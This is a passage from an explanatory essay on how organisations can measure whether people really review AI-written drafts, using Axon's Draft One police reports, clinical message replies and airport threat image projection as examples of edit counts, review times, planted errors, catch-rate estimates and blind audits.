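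Style can account for most of the edits in other professions as well. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, at least a fifth of the physicians edited each faulty draft and left the error in. Counting the edits that corrected something wrong is more informative than counting all edits. An organisation could show a second expert 100 passages before and after editing, and ask whether each edit corrected a fact, added something important, altered only the wording or made the text worse. This would show what reviewers catch and what damage they do, but not the errors they miss in passages they didn't edit.

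This kind of analysis requires the original draft. In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found that Axon's Draft One did not keep that draft, so nobody could later tell which words came from the AI and which from the officer. Axon has since added an option for American police departments to keep the first draft, but it is off by default.

### Time spent

Review time is most informative when it is too short for someone to have read the draft. A standard Draft One report has 300 to 500 words and takes about 75 to 125 seconds to read at four words a second. An officer who signs such a draft 15 seconds after first seeing it has not read it.

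A supervisor has to know when the software started timing before treating a short review time as a sign that the officer skipped the draft. Draft One first displays the draft in a preview, and the officer then inserts it into the report. If timing starts at insertion, an officer who read the preview carefully may seem not to have read the draft. Short times can also be legitimate when the draft is a line or two long, when the reviewer only needs to check a date against a calendar, or when the reviewer wrote the text that the AI condensed.

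A short review time is stronger evidence of carelessness than a long one is of care, because a doctor may open a draft, take a phone call and approve the draft ten minutes later without reading it. If a hospital sets a minimum time, doctors can meet it by leaving the draft open.

Patterns across many drafts are stronger evidence than any single review. A reviewer who reads the drafts will usually spend longer on 500 words than on 50, and longer on a change of medication than on directions to the clinic. A reviewer who spends about 12 seconds on every draft, whatever it contains, is probably not reading the longer ones. Logging whether the reviewer opened the patient's record or the recording also helps, although a reviewer can open a record without finding the relevant line.

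### Planted errors at airports

Airports have long had a similar problem. Security officers examine X-ray images of bags for weapons and bombs, which are so rare that an officer could miss every one for years without anyone noticing. Many airports therefore use software called threat image projection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how the software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the officer reports it.

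The officer gets regular feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide. The projected threats also make targets more common, which should counteract officers' tendency to miss a larger share of them when they are rare. The airport gets a hit rate for each officer. At many airports, EU rules require officers who fall below a minimum to take further training and pass a test before they return to screening.

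At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, officers caught 88 percent of the projected threats. That figure reliably indicates how well officers catch real threats only if the projected ones look real. The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images. After adjusting for the sample's disproportionate share of missed images, they found that 34 percent showed a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario. For example, a gun might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. The problem affected 65 percent of images with the threat projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8 percent of those with a bag or suitcase.

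If screeners learn to spot these flaws, the hit rate partly measures how well they recognise the test. They may even start looking for flaws instead of weapons. Planting errors in drafts carries the same risk, since reviewers may learn what a planted error looks like.

### Planted errors in police reports

Draft One has an optional setting that adds what Axon calls "obvious errors" to a draft. One of Axon's examples is a sentence about a spy network of highly trained squirrels. According to the guide, the errors appear only after the officer inserts the draft into the report, so an officer who reads only the preview will not see them. The officer must remove every inserted error before submitting the report or copying the draft.

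Perhaps few departments use this option. *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024), an American Civil Liberties Union paper, quotes Axon's chief executive saying that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it". In Colorado, Westword (2025) found that police in Frederick and Wheat Ridge had the option turned on, while those in Arvada and Westminster had disabled it. Four departments are too few to estimate how common the option is, and its use may have changed since the chief executive spoke.

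The setting gives officers a reason to look at the text, but it is a poor measure of how well they check it. An officer who misses the squirrels gets an error message and can go back to find them. The log entries listed in Axon's guide don't include blocked attempts, so a department can't use them to count the inserted errors an officer missed the first time. The original drafts that departments can now keep don't contain the inserted errors either. Axon could make the setting a test by recording whether any of the errors remained when the officer first pressed "submit", while still blocking the report until they were gone.

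The planted errors would also have to be realistic. An officer can spot squirrels while skimming, without comparing any claim with what happened. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* recommends planting the kinds of errors AI is likely to make, and notes that Axon's planted errors are different. It describes a real AI error from a research project at Carnegie Mellon University. The input said that an assault victim had not gone to a medical facility and gave no reason, but the AI's report claimed that the victim had refused transport.

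In the same project, experienced officers corrected prepared reports that contained invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order. They missed many of the problems, including a false statement that the suspect was holding a knife when the police encountered him. The officers had no training in editing AI text and were taking part in a university exercise, so they might do better at work. Still, an officer who removes every obvious error, such as an out-of-place squirrel, could easily miss a plausible one like the knife.

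### Estimating how many errors escape

An organisation can estimate how many real errors its reviewers miss by planting known errors in the drafts they review. Suppose a hospital plants 20 errors in the drafts a doctor reviews over several months. She catches 14 of them, or 70 percent, and also finds 7 real errors. If she catches real errors at the same rate, the drafts contained about 10 of them (7/0.7), and she missed about 3.

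Planting twenty errors gives only a rough estimate of the share that reviewers catch. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 88 percent, so the number of errors they miss is also uncertain.

| Share of real errors the doctor catches | Estimated real errors | Estimated escaped errors |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 8 | 1 |
| 70% | 10 | 3 |
| 46% | 15 | 8 |
| 35% | 20 | 13 |

The last row shows what happens if real errors are harder to find than planted ones. If the doctor caught 70 percent of the planted errors but only 35 percent of the real ones, 13 real errors escaped instead of 3. The hospital can't tell which case it is in, because it sees 14 planted errors and 7 real ones caught either way. The estimate therefore depends most on the assumption that planted and real errors are equally hard to find.

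Planted errors can be made more plausible by copying errors that the same tool has made before, especially ones that an audit found after a reviewer had missed them. The hospital should also calculate separate catch rates for different kinds of error. A doctor might catch 12 of 12 wrong drug names and 2 of 8 missing questions, which also adds up to 14 of 20 but calls for a different remedy.

A planted error can also be unusually easy or hard to catch. Airports can check how hard each threat image is to detect because they use it many times. Riz à Porta and colleagues calculated how often screeners missed each image over a year, with each image appearing about 376 times on average. A hospital that gives the same planted error to many doctors can learn whether a low score is due to the doctor or to the difficulty of the error.

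More planted errors narrow the range. With 70 caught out of 100, the interval is about 60 to 79 percent, and the estimate of escaped errors in the example is between 2 and 5. But if a doctor reviews 30 drafts a day and one in 50 contains a planted error, it takes about 33 working days to reach 20 planted errors and 167 to reach 100. Ten doctors together would reach 100 in about 17 days. The department could use their combined rate to tell whether review works overall, but not which doctor needs help. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a few officers who consistently miss planted errors may need training, while misses by many officers may point to a problem with the system.

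The hospital also has to count how many sound drafts the doctor stops, since someone who rejects everything would catch all 20 planted errors.

#### When a planted error gets out

The doctor in the example missed six planted errors. Without another safeguard, the hospital would have sent six patients false information it had written on purpose. A wrong dose could kill someone, and even a harmless error would be hard to explain to a patient who found out.

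The safest approach is for software to save the original sentence and restore it before the reply goes out. This works if the doctor approves the draft unchanged. If she has rewritten the paragraph around the error, the software may not be able to restore the original, so someone has to check the reply before it goes out. The hospital could instead plant errors only in replies to invented patients. This removes the danger because nobody would receive those replies, but a doctor who doesn't recognise the patient may guess that the message is a test.

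Axon's planted squirrels are a different compromise between accurate measurement and safety, because nobody would believe one that got into a final report. A more realistic error gives a better measurement but does more harm if reviewers miss it, so a hospital that plants a believable wrong dose needs a much more reliable way to remove it.

Planted errors can also make doctors feel that their employer is trying to trick them, and correcting these errors takes up their time. A doctor who finds a real error might assume it is a test and not report it to the tool's developer. Telling staff about the programme in advance, and telling them about each planted error straight after they review it, should make them less likely to feel tricked or to mistake real errors for tests. A hospital that wants honest results should also avoid punishing doctors for a few misses, which may only reflect chance.

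### Asking the reviewer to explain

A person who has reviewed something properly should be able to explain it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires an author to explain each paper submitted to its 2027 edition on video. Its program committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

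A hospital could test its review process on a small scale. An hour after a doctor approves a reply about nausea, a colleague could ask why the reply attributes the nausea to the acid-reflux drug and what would have changed the advice. If the doctor has no idea, they either didn't read the reply or didn't think about it. The colleague should ask soon, because a doctor who approves 60 replies a day will forget most of them within a week.

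Good answers are weaker evidence that review worked than bad answers are that it failed. An author can understand the idea behind a proof and still miss a mistake in one line. An author can also prepare a video from a script that an AI system wrote. A doctor may explain the draft's reasoning well because the draft was persuasive. Police reports are especially difficult because an officer may confidently remember a detail that came from the draft. Stanley suggests that officers record a spoken account of the incident, which software could then transcribe and tidy up. The recording would preserve the officer's memory in their own words, and a supervisor could compare it with the final report.

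### Blind audits

In a blind audit, independent experts check finished work without knowing how it was produced. The strongest version compares work done with AI and work done without it. For example, a hospital could randomly select which pat messages doctors answer by hand and which they answer by reviewing an AI draft. It would then remove anything that identified the method and give auditors the replies, the original messages and the patients' records.

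Lijo calls this audit the key instrument for judging whether AI saves time, and uses it to define excess escaped errors:

excess escaped errors = share of AI-assisted work with an error − share of unassisted work with an error

An error is anything the person responsible for the task would send back. The result can be negative if the AI system prevents mistakes that people make when working alone.

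This design avoids the main weakness of planted errors because the auditors look for any real errors. It also measures whether the released replies are better, which is what matters to patients, rather than how slowly a reviewer reads or how heavily they edit.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the result is due to review. For that, the auditors also need to check the unreviewed AI drafts, which is safe because nobody has to send them. Suppose the auditors find a serious error in 10 percent of the unreviewed drafts, 4 percent of the reviewed ones and 3 percent of the replies written by hand. A hospital that looked only at the first two figures would think the arrangement was a success, because review removed more than half of the errors, but patients would get slightly more accurate replies if doctors wrote them alone.

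Small differences take many audits to detect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 4 and 3 percent, the hospital would have to audit about 5,300 replies of each kind. About 280 of each are enough to tell 10 percent from 4. A hospital can therefore find out with a fairly small audit whether review does anything, even if it can't audit enough replies to find out whether AI drafts are slightly worse than replies written by hand. Showing that a tool is good enough to go unchecked takes hundreds of audits without an error.

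#### What auditors need to see

Auditors who read only the finished text can miss the same things that reviewers miss. A police captain in Oklahoma told the US Justice Department's COPS Office about an AI-generated report on an incident involving a victim and a person who spoke no English. The report included the victim's words but none of the other person's. Someone who read it without checking the recording might not realise that half of the conversation was missing.

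Axon ran a double-blind comparison of reports written with and without Draft One. According to Police Magazine, 24 experts, including district attorneys and police commanders, found the Draft One reports equal or better on completeness, neutrality, objectivity, terminology and coherence. These five qualities do not include accuracy against the recording. A report that wrongly says a suspect held a knife could still be neutral, coherent and correct in its terminology. The study is therefore only weak evidence that officers catch errors, though it is useful evidence about how the reports read.

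Blinding is also hard to maintain if auditors recognise the style of AI text, and they may then look harder for errors in it. Asking them to guess how each text was produced would show whether they can tell the difference. Auditors miss errors too, so a second auditor should check at least some of the texts independently.

#### Reviewers change with experience

An audit done in the first month of using a tool may not show how well review works in the sixth. Reviewers who are suspicious of the tool at first may come to trust it too much, or may learn which of its claims need checking. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with such changes over time.

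A tool's overall effect is the sum of an immediate effect, which occurs when someone first uses it, and a habituation effect, which comes from having used it for a while. Suppose doctors new to a drafting tool let through one error fewer per hundred replies than they would without it, but after six months let through three more than newcomers do. The overall effect is then two extra errors per hundred (−1 + 3), although a short trial would have found an improvement. The skilling effect is the difference in performance between people who lose the tool after using it and people who never had it. Measuring this would show whether doctors who review drafts get worse at writing their own replies.

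Wang and Baiocchi propose separating these effects by giving some people the tool throughout the trial, never giving it to others, and having the rest start or stop using it at different times. Randomly switching the tool on and off between cases for the same person can give misleading results, because experience with the tool may affect how that person works without it. Their mathematics covers tools that recommend a single decision, but they expect the same concepts to apply to tools that draft whole documents.

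#### What organisations have published

Organisations that use AI drafts have mostly published the measures that are easier to collect. The LearnLM trial reported approvals and edits, and hospitals in the Netherlands and New York reported how often clinicians used drafts and how long they took to reply. None of these figures measures the share of errors that reviewers missed.

The Federation of American Scientists reports that police in Boulder, Colorado, audited AI-generated reports monthly against video footage, and that police in Oklahoma City compared them with reports written by officers, but it gives no results for either. If Boulder's auditors also had the first AI drafts, they could count the errors that officers corrected and those that remained, then calculate a catch rate without planting errors in the drafts.
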